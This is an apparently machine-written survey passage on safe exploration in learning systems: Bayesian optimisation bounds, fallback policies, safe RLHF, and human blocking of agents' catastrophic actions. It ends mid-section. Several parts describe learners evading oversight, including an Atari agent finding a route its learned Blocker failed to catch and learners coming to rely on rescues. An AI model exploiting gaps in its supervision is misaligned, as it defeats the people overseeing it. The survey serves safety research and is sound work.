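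*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that engineers currently have no reliable way to bound the norm from what they usually know. Assuming a very large norm doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can tell in advance which number would be large enough, and in the table, doubling the assumed norm stopped more than two thirds of runs from starting.

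The last row of the table covers LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which Fiedler and colleagues propose as a remedy. It adds new settings by the cart's rule, which needs only $L$ and a limit on the noise. If both are correct, LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee allows a small chance of error.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test next, but a bad model can now only waste tests. A team can therefore set $\beta$ to 2, or change it halfway through, without affecting safety. LoSBO lacks a proof that it will explore well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck on some unusual functions, though they saw no such case in their experiments.

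False alarms are a practical problem. Near the edge of the cart's range, a true gap of 4 centimetres can give a reading of −6, which looks like a collision and might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the allowance for noise if false alarms matter. The cart's first extension then shrinks from 0.6 to 0.55.

### Estimating the missing constant

LoSBO replaces an obscure number with two that engineers can interpret, but someone still has to supply them. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving $L$ from physics or from a detailed simulator. For the cart, a brake test on the actual floor would be enough. A simulator that leaves out the wet floor would give the wrong $L$, so using a simulator can reintroduce the sim-to-real gap.

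Estimating $L$ from the system's own data is circular, because the team needs $L$ to know which measurements are safe to take. Safe data can also be misleading. With the weak brakes, the cart leaves a gap of 2.05 metres from a speed of 0.5 metres per second and 1.3 metres from 1 metre per second. The slope between these readings is 1.5, which seems to confirm $L=2$, but the steep part of the curve lies at higher speeds that the team has not yet tried.

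Danger is often greatest where a small change in a setting causes the largest change in a system's response. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a position that a controller multiplies by $a$ at every step. With $a=0.9999$, the position shrinks towards zero, and a starting value of 1 becomes about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. With $a=1.0001$, it grows without limit, and the same starting value becomes about 22,000. Data from values of $a$ a little below 1 would give little warning of this growth.

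Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) nonetheless try to estimate the norm in *PACSBO*, noting that Lipschitz bounds and noise limits are usually unknown too. Their method starts with the norm of the fitted curve, which tends to be lower than that of the true function. A neural network trained on practice problems uses it to predict the true norm. The method then checks this prediction against the average norm of thousands of randomly generated curves that pass close to all the readings so far. If the prediction is below this average plus a margin, the method generates more curves, and if the prediction still falls short, it multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

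This makes the method most cautious when it has the least data. In an example where the true norm was 1, the prediction had to exceed 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. On a real machine that balances a pendulum upright, PACSBO made no unsafe test in 15 trials. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that the random curves have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if the true norm is very large and there are few readings. Both conditions can hold when a system first starts acting in a dangerous setting. They proved a bound on the norm but left a proof of safety for later work.

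The 2025 paper gives that proof by assuming instead that the norm of the true function is one more draw from the distribution that produced the norms of the random curves. If so, a norm that exceeds most of the 1,000 random ones will probably exceed the true one. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low twice. The method also tuned the pendulum's controller over 30 trials without an unsafe test.

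The guarantee is looser than these results. With the settings used in the experiments, it ensures that an entire run stays safe with a probability of at least $0.9\times0.99$, or about 89%. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the assumption would require a way to sample from the process by which nature produced the function. Nobody has one, so choosing how to generate the random curves amounts to choosing a prior. Data can refine the estimate but cannot show that the true function belongs among the random curves.

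Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. The designer specifies how to generate random curves, which may include sudden jumps. The method draws many curves that fit the readings and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as its bounds. This can protect a machine against a sudden jump if the designer included such jumps. But it lacks the worst-case protection of SafeOpt, which covers every function whose norm is within the stated bound.

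### Safe settings out of reach

Even with correct constants, these methods find only settings they can reach through other safe settings. A two-legged robot might be stable at a walk and at a run but fall at the speeds in between. If SafeOpt starts from the walking speeds, it never tests running, even if running would be much faster.

A precise guarantee therefore has to specify which settings SafeOpt can reach. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) defines them using a small margin $\delta$. The definition starts with the initial safe set and adds every setting that would pass the safety rule if the algorithm knew the values inside the set to within $\delta$. This step repeats until no new setting qualifies. The best setting in the final set is the *reachable optimum*. The algorithm is guaranteed to get within $\delta$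 of that setting's value, though the true optimum may be far better.

Someone who already knows one safe running speed can add it to the initial safe set. Otherwise, varying a second quantity, such as the length of the robot's stride, may open a safe path around the dangerous speeds. But SafeOpt has to check a grid of settings. With 100 values per quantity, the grid has 10,000 points for two quantities and 10 billion for five. Fiedler and colleagues describe such methods as impractical beyond about three quantities. They also propose a version of LoSBO that needs no grid, because its safe set is a collection of balls around the tested settings, and ordinary search methods work inside each ball.

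### Irregular noise

Most versions of SafeOpt assume that noise is equally large at every setting and that extreme readings are very rare. Radar and lidar sensors can violate these assumptions, as can machines that shake more at some settings than at others. The 2025 paper on noise models instead simulates the noise many times and uses the largest simulated value as a bound. With the paper's parameters, the first bound is the largest of 71 simulated values, and the real noise should exceed it no more than 10% of the time.

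In an artificial test, the noise grew with the setting and sometimes took extreme values. The standard method tested an unsafe setting, while the new one stayed safe. But the comparison favored the new method, because the standard method used a noise level of 0.00001 when the typical noise at a setting of 0.5 was around 0.1. In a second test, the new method tuned a simulated robot arm through 200 experiments without a violation. Users still have to know the norm, and know the noise well enough to simulate it.

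### When the learner has to travel

SafeOpt can jump from one setting to any other in its safe set, but a rover has to drive to each new place, and it can get stuck on safe ground at the bottom of a crater if it can't climb out. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) therefore requires that nearby readings show a new location is safe, that the rover can enter it from the existing safe area, and that the rover can return to that area without leaving safe ground.

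CoLSafe-MDP first goes to the most uncertain places from which the safe area might grow. Once uncertainty is low enough everywhere in the safe area, it stops expanding that area and plans for reward. It replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings within a distance $\lambda$. The computation for each new reading then stays constant, whereas with a Gaussian process it grows with the cube of the number of readings.

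The average takes little compute, but it is inexact because it includes readings from places with different slopes. Its error bound is $L\lambda$ plus a noise term, and only the noise term shrinks as more data arrive.

Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP on a 40-by-40 map made from orbital images of Mars. Slopes above 29 degrees, about a sixth of the map, counted as unsafe. Compared with an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, CoLSafe-MDP classified nearly three times as many places as safe and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds rather than 10.73. It never entered unsafe ground, while the earlier method did once.

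Some of these differences come from the set-up. The earlier method was designed to stop expanding once its best plan stayed inside the known area, and in these tests it used a fixed confidence factor of 4.1. Murali and colleagues also gave their own method exact knowledge of how the rover moves, and the same $L$ of 0.08 per cell they had used on an artificial grid. If that value was too low for real Martian ground, the guarantee did not apply, and the lack of safety violations was due to this particular map.

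The value of $L$ also makes the method conservative. The bound on a cell's slope is never tighter than 0.08, and extending it to the next cell adds another 0.08. The method therefore cannot use a cell with an estimated slope of more than about 21.5 degrees to add its neighbor, no matter how many readings the rover takes. The artificial grid also did not test the third condition, because a rover that can step back the way it came never gets trapped.

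### Caution about dangers that nobody listed

The cart's team knows that the danger is the wall, and the rover's designers know that it is steep ground. An agent with broader tasks can do harm in ways that its designers never thought to measure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that is cautious even about these. It keeps a list of world-models, each a complete account of how the world responds to actions, and weights each one by its prior probability and by how well it has predicted events so far. At every step the agent does the following:

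1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they cover a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%. This share sets how pessimistic the agent is.
2. It judges every policy by its expected reward in whichever of those worlds is worst for it, and picks the policy that does best by this measure.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and computes how well the mentor would do in that world.
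4. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's score beats its own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case score is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Early on, a very pessimistic agent can't rule out worlds in which anything it does ends badly. Its worst-case score is then zero, so the mentor acts and provides the first data. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Unlike agents that have to try everything, this one leaves many possibilities untested forever.

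Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened. The designer can pick any class of events up to some level of complexity, and any small probability of failure. The designer can then choose the list of world-models so that, for each event in the class, some level of pessimism keeps the agent from being the first to cause it, except with that small probability. This holds for the agent's whole lifetime, and the designer doesn't have to describe the event.

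The reason is clearest for an action that is certain to cause the event. Suppose the list includes a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens and gives no reward from then on. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so the twin's probability stays a constant fraction of the true world's. Say the true world has a probability of 10% and the twin a hundredth of that, or 0.1%. An agent that considers 99.9% of the total probability leaves out less than 0.1%, so it has to include the twin. Causing the event then has a worst-case score of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

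The theorem does not rule out the mentor causing the event. It also does not cover repeats of an event that has already happened, since the evidence may by then have ruled out the twin. The designer also has to set the level of pessimism high enough. In the example, an agent that considers only 95% of the probability could leave out the twin and go ahead. A designer who doesn't know how probable the relevant twins are can't find out by trying, for the same reason that a team can't find out $L$ that way.

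The agent also needs far more computation than any real computer can provide. If its list contains every world that a program could simulate, it has to reweight infinitely many programs after each observation, then search through policies that may depend on its entire history. The paper includes a procedure for approximating the agent, but Cohen and Hutter accept intractability in exchange for assuming so little about the world. They hope that practical approximations will keep some of the agent's caution.

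*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a program sees handwritten digits and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, which can be thought of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, the program sees pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct. A standard program, which trusts its best guess of the rewards, chose the eleventh action less than 2% of the time.

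The cautious version trains many neural networks on the same digits, each from a different random start. Their predictions are similar for digits but often differ for a boot. To choose a policy, the method repeatedly draws $N$ of the networks and uses only the $k$ of those that predict the lowest rewards.

Suppose half the networks predict a reward of 0.9 for calling a boot an "8" and half predict 0. The average is 0.45, which is higher than the 0.25 for asking for help. If the method draws five networks and uses only the lowest prediction, "8" scores 0.9 only when all five predict 0.9, which happens one time in 32. Its average score is then about 0.03, so the method asks for help.

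Nobody told the program which action was safe or what an unfamiliar picture looks like. Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that it also behaved cautiously in harder tasks, including one where the cautious action depended on the situation and a simple driving task that required planning several steps ahead. It became more cautious as the researchers lowered $k$ relative to $N$.

The method protects a trained system that meets something new, but it doesn't make the training safe. The program could give as many wrong answers about digits as it needed to because they did no harm. The method also won't make the program cautious if all the networks make the same mistake about a boot. The value the networks give the eleventh action on unfamiliar pictures is a guess too. They predicted that it would earn 0.25 on clothing, which they weren't trained on, because it had earned that on every digit.

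## Exploring with a fallback policy in reserve

A *fallback policy* is a trusted, usually mediocre policy that can take over when an action looks risky. An insulin pump needs one because it has to keep dosing the patient after it abandons an experiment, whereas a program that reads digits can ask for help and stop. The pump's fallback could be the hospital's old dosing program. A fallback can also come from past records or a simulator, and in some systems it is a person.

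The learner may try something new only while the fallback could still take over and keep the total harm within a set limit. It can therefore enter situations that the fallback would avoid, as long as the fallback could bring it back without exceeding that limit.

### The switching rule

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, starts from a set of plausible models of how the system responds to actions. After $n$ episodes, a model $f$ belongs to the set if, for every state and action,

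$$|f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a),$$

where $\mu_n$ is the best prediction from the data, $\sigma_n$ its uncertainty and $\beta_n$ a confidence factor like SafeOpt's. If the best prediction for the next glucose reading is 110 mg/dl, the uncertainty is 5 and the factor is 2, every plausible model predicts between 100 and 120. New data shrink the set, and a model that drops out never returns.

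The fallback's pessimistic cost is the highest expected cost of following it from the present state in any plausible model. Finding the worst model exactly is too hard, so SOOPER runs the fallback in the best-guess model and charges $c(s,a)+\lambda\lVert\sigma_n(s,a)\rVert$ for each step. With a large enough $\lambda$, this total is at least as high as the true worst case. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the same estimate for a run that starts with the new action $a$ and then follows the fallback. At step $t$, the learner may take its action only if

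$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $d$ is the budget. Otherwise the fallback takes over and stays in control until the episode ends.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the pump may leave the patient's glucose below 70 mg/dl for 10 minutes a day and has used 6 of them. If a pessimistic estimate is that giving the new dose and then falling back to the old program would add 3.5 minutes, the total is 9.5 and the pump gives the dose. If the estimate is 4.2 minutes, the total is 10.2 and the old program takes over.

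The old program can still meet the budget because the previous dose had to pass the same test. Say 5.5 minutes of the budget had been used before that dose, and the pessimistic estimate for the dose and falling back afterwards was 4.3 minutes. The expected total for the day was then at most 9.8 minutes, provided the old program took over next. This total is an average over everything that could have happened after the dose, so if the patient reacted unusually badly, the old program may start from a state where it can no longer keep that day under 10 minutes.

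### Practising in the learned model

Between episodes, the learner practises in the model it has fitted so far, where unsafe actions cause no harm. A practice run ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the fallback. The learner then receives a final reward equal to the lowest total reward the fallback would earn from there in any plausible model. If this final reward is 20, a plan that avoids the fallback is better only if it earns more than 20 from that point on.

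Ending the runs this way turns a problem with a safety constraint into an unconstrained one, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. SOOPER also gives a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Data from those states lower the pessimistic estimate of the fallback's cost, which leaves more of the safety budget for new actions.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost of every episode stays within the budget. It has four assumptions:

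- **Noise.** Random disturbances add to the next state, are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero.
- **Smoothness.** The dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz bounds.
- **Limited complexity.** The designer knows a bound on the norm of the dynamics, the same quantity that engineers have no reliable way to bound for SafeOpt.
- **A safe fallback.** From the usual starting states, the fallback meets the budget in every model that is plausible before learning begins. From any state, its true cost is also no higher than that of the best policy within the budget.

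The penalty weight $\lambda$ that the proof requires can be very large. With a discount of 0.99, seven state variables, costs of at most 1 per step, a confidence factor of 2 and noise of 0.1 (all chosen for illustration), it is about 7,200. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step then adds 7 to the estimated cost, which is most of a budget of 10. When Wendl and colleagues tried several weights on the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, larger weights kept the cost within the limit more consistently but earned less reward. They also measured uncertainty by the disagreement between neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

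### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained fallbacks with SPiDR in five simulated tasks and then changed the dynamics before SOOPER began to learn. Over five random seeds per task, SOOPER kept its average cost within the budget throughout learning and earned at least about as much reward as every competing method that also stayed within the budget. SOOPER stayed within the budget even when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1, which breaks the assumption about noise.

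A fallback trained on a similar task also speeds up learning. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one used to train its fallback. SOOPER and a version of SAILR, an earlier method, both started from the policy trained on the wider goal. SOOPER learned the task faster than this version of SAILR, which could only brake when an action looked risky. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes.

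In a hardware test, a remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions a second had to reach a goal behind three tires. SOOPER ended with roughly twice the reward of its simulator-trained fallback, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout five repetitions. It also worked with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten minutes of driving. Five repetitions provide little evidence about rare failures. The cost of a collision also depends on the car's energy, so a gentle bump counts little toward the limit.

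### What other methods ask of the safe policy

SAILR, introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021), also hands control to a fallback during a run. ActSafe (*ActSafe*, As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) and SBSRL (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) use a safe policy only as a starting point.

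| Method | What it needs at the start | What it guarantees under its assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | A fallback within budget in every initially plausible model | Expected cost within budget in every episode, and regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes |
| SAILR | A fallback that is safe from the starting state, a risk estimate for each action, and known unsafe states | A limit on risk during training, and a final policy almost as safe as the fallback even without it |
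| ActSafe | At least one policy within budget | Expected cost within budget in every episode, and eventually a policy close to the best one reachable |
| SBSRL | A policy below the budget by a margin $\Delta$ in every initially plausible model | The same as ActSafe |

SAILR compares the risk of a proposed action with the risk of letting the fallback act instead, and hands control to the fallback if the difference exceeds a threshold. It keeps no running total of these differences, so small risks can add up. With a threshold of 0.001, a hundred accepted actions could together raise the chance of failure by 0.1.

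SAILR's bound on lost reward depends on how often the rule would override the best policy. With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 200 times the probability of an override, plus the learner's own training error. The highest possible total reward is 100, so the bound is useless once that probability reaches one half. Wendl and colleagues object that nothing in SAILR's theory ensures that overrides become rare.

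ActSafe first runs the safe policies that visit the most uncertain states, and only later optimizes for reward. In two small control tasks, it explored with no unsafe behaviour, while a version that treated its best-guess model as correct behaved unsafely. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues let every method collect 200,000 steps of data beforehand without penalizing unsafe behaviour. They compare this initial collection to a supervised setting, but these steps would be the most dangerous ones for a real robot.

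SBSRL draws models at random and runs only policies that stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. Such a policy is safe in reality if at least one of the models is close enough to the truth. The reduction has to be smaller than $\Delta$, since otherwise the starting policy might not qualify. With four state variables, a norm bound of 3 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a minimum of 200 million models, no matter how loose a match is required. Vignola and colleagues consider this a conservative worst case and used 30 models in their small tasks.

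For the race car, they used a version of the method with five neural networks, which they say the theorems do not cover. In three runs of 75 episodes each, the car improved on its starting policy and kept its safety cost within a limit that allowed light contact with the tires. A version that only had to meet the limit on average across the networks had higher safety costs.

### Why slack sets the pace

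The *slack* is the difference between the budget and the fallback's expected cost. Suppose that the budget is 10 per episode, the fallback costs 9 on average, and an untested policy could cost up to 100. If the learner runs the untested policy in a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of episodes, it needs

$$9(1-p)+100p\le 10,$$

so it can explore in one episode out of 91. If the fallback costs only 5, the learner can explore in one out of 19, and it collects new data almost five times as fast. An exploratory episode may still cost 100, since only the expected cost meets the budget.

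ActSafe's rule for adding policies shows the same dependence without any randomizing. A new policy qualifies if the pessimistic cost of a known safe policy, plus the most that the change could add, is within the budget. With a budget of 10 and a pessimistic cost of 7, a change may add at most 3. If more data bring the pessimistic cost down to 5, a change may add up to 5. In 100-step episodes with costs of up to 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a Lipschitz bound of 1 on the dynamics, a slack of 5 lets the new policy's actions differ from the old ones by only about 0.00005 on average.

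The learner can use only the slack it can prove. If the fallback's true cost is 2 but the data are still compatible with a cost of 9, the learner has little freedom to explore. Early data about the fallback can therefore be more useful than data about anything new.

Theory gives the relationship more exactly for smaller, discrete problems. In *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (2021), the bound on regret is inversely proportional to the slack, so halving the slack doubles the bound. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner that already knows a policy with slack can avoid violations altogether with high probability, while its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. If such a policy exists but the learner has to find it, the guarantee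 is only that the total violation stays bounded.

Yu and colleagues take the fallback's expected cost as given, but a learner can also measure the slack by repeating the safe action for a while, as *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021) suggests. This can take many episodes. If an episode's cost can range from 0 to 100, a standard bound requires about 2,400 episodes to show with 95% confidence that the true average is at most 2.5 above the measured one. That margin might be small enough for a slack of 5, but for a slack of 1, a margin of 0.5 would take about 60,000 episodes.

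### Safe training from human feedback

A language model in training has no old program that can take over halfway through an answer. The method Chen and colleagues published in November 2026 therefore has to keep every policy it runs during training within the harmlessness constraints. They call this requirement SafeX-RLHF.

They assume that the developer knows a starting policy that meets every constraint with some margin. Their example is a model that has already learned from written examples of good answers. They also assume that, whenever some margins are small, a change to the model exists that would increase all of them at once. Each round of training then works as follows:

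1. Raters judge whether a sample of the model's answers is acceptable. The method estimates each safety margin from these judgments and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The method alters the model slightly in many random directions, and raters compare the altered models' answers with the original's. This shows which changes make the answers more helpful or less harmful.
3. The method computes an update that favors helpfulness but moves away from any limit that is close. This push grows without bound as a margin approaches zero.
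4. It makes the update small enough that no margin can lose more than half its value.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with simulated raters. Over 300 updates, the smallest estimated margin was +0.025, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A standard method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies broke the limit, the worst by 0.51.

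The protection needs a huge amount of feedback. The experiment adjusted only eight numbers in the model, but its settings imply about 520,000 simulated judgments per update, or about 157 million for a full run. The constraint applies to expected harmlessness across prompts, so a policy with a positive margin can still give a dangerous answer to a particular user.

### How a fallback fails, and what the logs show

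A fallback may be safe only from familiar states. The old dosing program may have an excellent record because it never treated a patient who had just received an unusually large dose. SAILR's theory only requires the fallback to be safe from the starting state, so the system has to use its risk estimates to determine which other states the fallback is safe from.

The log should record the pessimistic cost estimate at every takeover and the actual cost that followed. A single day's cost can exceed the estimate by bad luck, but if the estimates average 3.8 and the actual costs average 6, the estimates are too low. The team should also compare takeovers in familiar and unfamiliar states, since a good overall average can hide failures in the unfamiliar ones. As the learner improves and takeovers become rare, this evidence goes out of date, and the team may have to call the fallback on purpose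 to test it.

Even a good fallback fails if it takes over too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) require the states that trigger an automatic rescue to surround the unsafe ones, so that no single step leads from outside the trigger zone into an unsafe state. Delays widen the zone needed. At 60 steps a second, a car moving at 3 metres a second travels 20 centimetres during a four-step delay. Vignola and colleagues included recent measurements and commands in the car's state so that their models could account for such delays.

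When the system switches to the fallback too late, harm appears in the log within the first few steps after the takeover, in situations the fallback handles well if it gets control earlier. The log needs to record when the alarm went off and when the fallback first acted, because a slow handover and an alarm threshold set too high lead to the same crash.

A learner may also come to rely on being rescued, since it has no reason to avoid danger if rescues carry no penalty. Turchetta and colleagues therefore limit the learner's expected number of rescues. If it averages at most 0.02 rescues per run and at most 0.01 failures that the rescuer cannot prevent, it will average at most 0.03 failures per run once the rescuer is gone. They report that training was a thousand times safer than with existing methods, even with rescuers that could not guarantee safety.

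The warning sign is that takeovers per episode stay level or rise while the reward improves. When Wendl and colleagues let SOOPER's practice runs continue past the point where the fallback would take over, costs stayed high in two tasks. When the runs ended at that point, the learner called the fallback less and less often. A team that plans to remove the fallback should first run the learner without it in a simulator.

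Finally, the cost signal may miss the harm. If the pump's cost counts only minutes below 70 mg/dl, a patient can stay at 300 all day and the recorded cost will be zero. The high glucose doesn't trigger the switching rule, so the log shows a low cost and few takeovers, just as it would if everything were going well. The team can find this kind of failure only by comparing the log with records that don't depend on the cost signal, such as symptoms, complaints and repair bills. The comparison should include days with a recorded cost of zero, which a review that starts from the alarms would miss.

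## Having people supervise the first actions

The main attraction of human supervision is that people recognize many kinds of harm that no designer listed. For example, even if the pump's cost signal counted only low glucose readings, a nurse at the bedside would see that a patient with high glucose was thirsty and drowsy, and could step in.

A person can watch everything the learner does and block dangerous actions, or the learner can act alone and ask a mentor when it is unsure. Both arrangements need someone who knows what is dangerous. A watcher must also be ready to notice danger at any moment without being prompted. A mentor only has to answer questions, so safety in that arrangement also depends on the learner asking at the right times.

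### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

The founding experiment on blocking is by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*. It builds on a framework from Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, in which the supervisor doesn't need to know how the learner works inside. The procedure is as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action, and the person sees it before it takes effect.
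2. If the action is catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty in place of its reward.
3. The system records each state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
4. A neural network, the Blocker, trains on these records to imitate the person's decisions.
5. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, it replaces the person for good.

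An action counts as catastrophic if the person considers it unacceptable even at the start of training, so nobody has to define the term formally. The researchers picked one catastrophic outcome for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching the Coyote that chases the player. Two of the researchers watched about four and a half hours of slowed-down play. The Blocker then supervised 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

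Without supervision, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other learners, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

A comparison learner received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked its actions, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because it kept forgetting to avoid the zone. Once it had mostly stopped entering, it received few penalties to learn from, and the probability it gave to the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. A long record of good behaviour was therefore no reason to remove the Blocker.

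Supervision worked less well in Road Runner, where it cut deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The game rewards a player for dying at the right moment, because the player then repeats part of the easy first level and collects more points there than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of 16 million frames. Then the learner found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. Deaths rose almost to the unsupervised level, probably because this looked too different from the training images for the Blocker to detect the danger.

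Saunders and colleagues needed only 20 minutes to correct wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate twentyfold. But they made the correction after the deaths had happened. A learner that tries millions of actions and repeats whichever ones earn reward is in effect searching for gaps in its supervision, so a first million frames without failures is little evidence that the seventeenth million will be safe.

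### How much watching this takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to about 4.4 hours.

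The Pong figure is low because an untrained learner makes mistakes constantly. Once it has learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rises to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner already this careful, people would have had to watch around the clock for 110 days to collect 120 examples. So demonstrations and simulator practice make the first actions safer, but people then have to supervise for much longer to train the Blocker.

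Harder games would take people longer to supervise. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can fall from ledges in many different rooms, a learner of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching it would take a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years without a break.

It is also hard to judge a classifier that must never miss from only 120 examples. If the Blocker caught 120 out of 120 new attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Saunders and colleagues therefore had the Blocker stop anything slightly suspicious. They suggest starting with a very strict threshold and relaxing it only until the learner can make progress.

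A person could prevent every catastrophe in the experiment at the last moment, which is not true of many real ones. When a player loses a point in Pong, the decisive error often came hundreds of frames earlier, and a nurse who sees glucose falling cannot take back the insulin. The task also has to be slow enough for a person to react. Where an action can wait, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the software hold anything that seems new for a person to judge later. The person then no longer has to watch, but the software must never mistake a new danger for a familiar situation.

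### Takeovers on real robots

Besides blocking actions, operators in robot training often take over the arm when something goes wrong, and the corrected movements become training data. In one such method, HIL-SERL, the operator may control the arm for more than half of the training.

In *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues try to hand most of this work to software. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses what controls the arm: the policy that is still learning, a controller that steers back to a recorded successful path, or a program that assembles the task from basic movements, using estimates of where the objects are. The scheduler learns from results which choice works best, with a small penalty for using either helper. At regular intervals, it also lets the learning policy run briefly without automated help, because the helpers could otherwise hide how good or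 bad the policy had become.

The tests used a single robot arm on five tasks: moving a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

| Method | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

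The gain in success was modest, at 18 more successes in 300 test runs. The drop in human control is the more important result, but the robot didn't learn alone, since the helpers and the operator together still controlled 56% of training steps. In an experiment on two of the tasks, a learner with no help at all never succeeded. On the ring task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

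Human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states. The ring task took 131 minutes and about 82,000 steps, of which people controlled 0.30%, or roughly 24 seconds. Human takeover remained the last layer of safety, so someone had to be ready for all 131 minutes, but the percentages count only the time a person spent steering. Lin and colleagues report success and human effort but no measure of damage.

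Automated helpers can also miss failures. In one run, AutoSERL's gripper closed without the ring in it. The software guided the arm back to the recorded path and would have moved the empty gripper to the target if a person had not stepped in.

### A model of a learner that asks

In DAgger, an expert labels the states a learner reaches. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over. Another variant, ThriftyDAgger, has the software decide when to call the supervisor by estimating how novel and how risky the situation is.

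The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives this second arrangement a mathematical form. In each round $t$ the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who then acts according to a fixed policy $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, provided none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and the learner's regret is how far its chance falls short of the mentor's:

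$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The aim is for both this regret and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as the run gets longer.

The learner never sees the payoffs. A pump could have an uneventful day whether the risk was one in a million or one in ten, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. The standard is also only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a 0.1% chance of disaster per round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely, and a learner with zero regret does no better.

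To learn from an answer, the learner has to be able to reuse it. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from a similar input $x'$ costs little:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

They call this local generalization. It plays the part that a Lipschitz bound plays for the braking cart.

### Why asking rarely can be fatal

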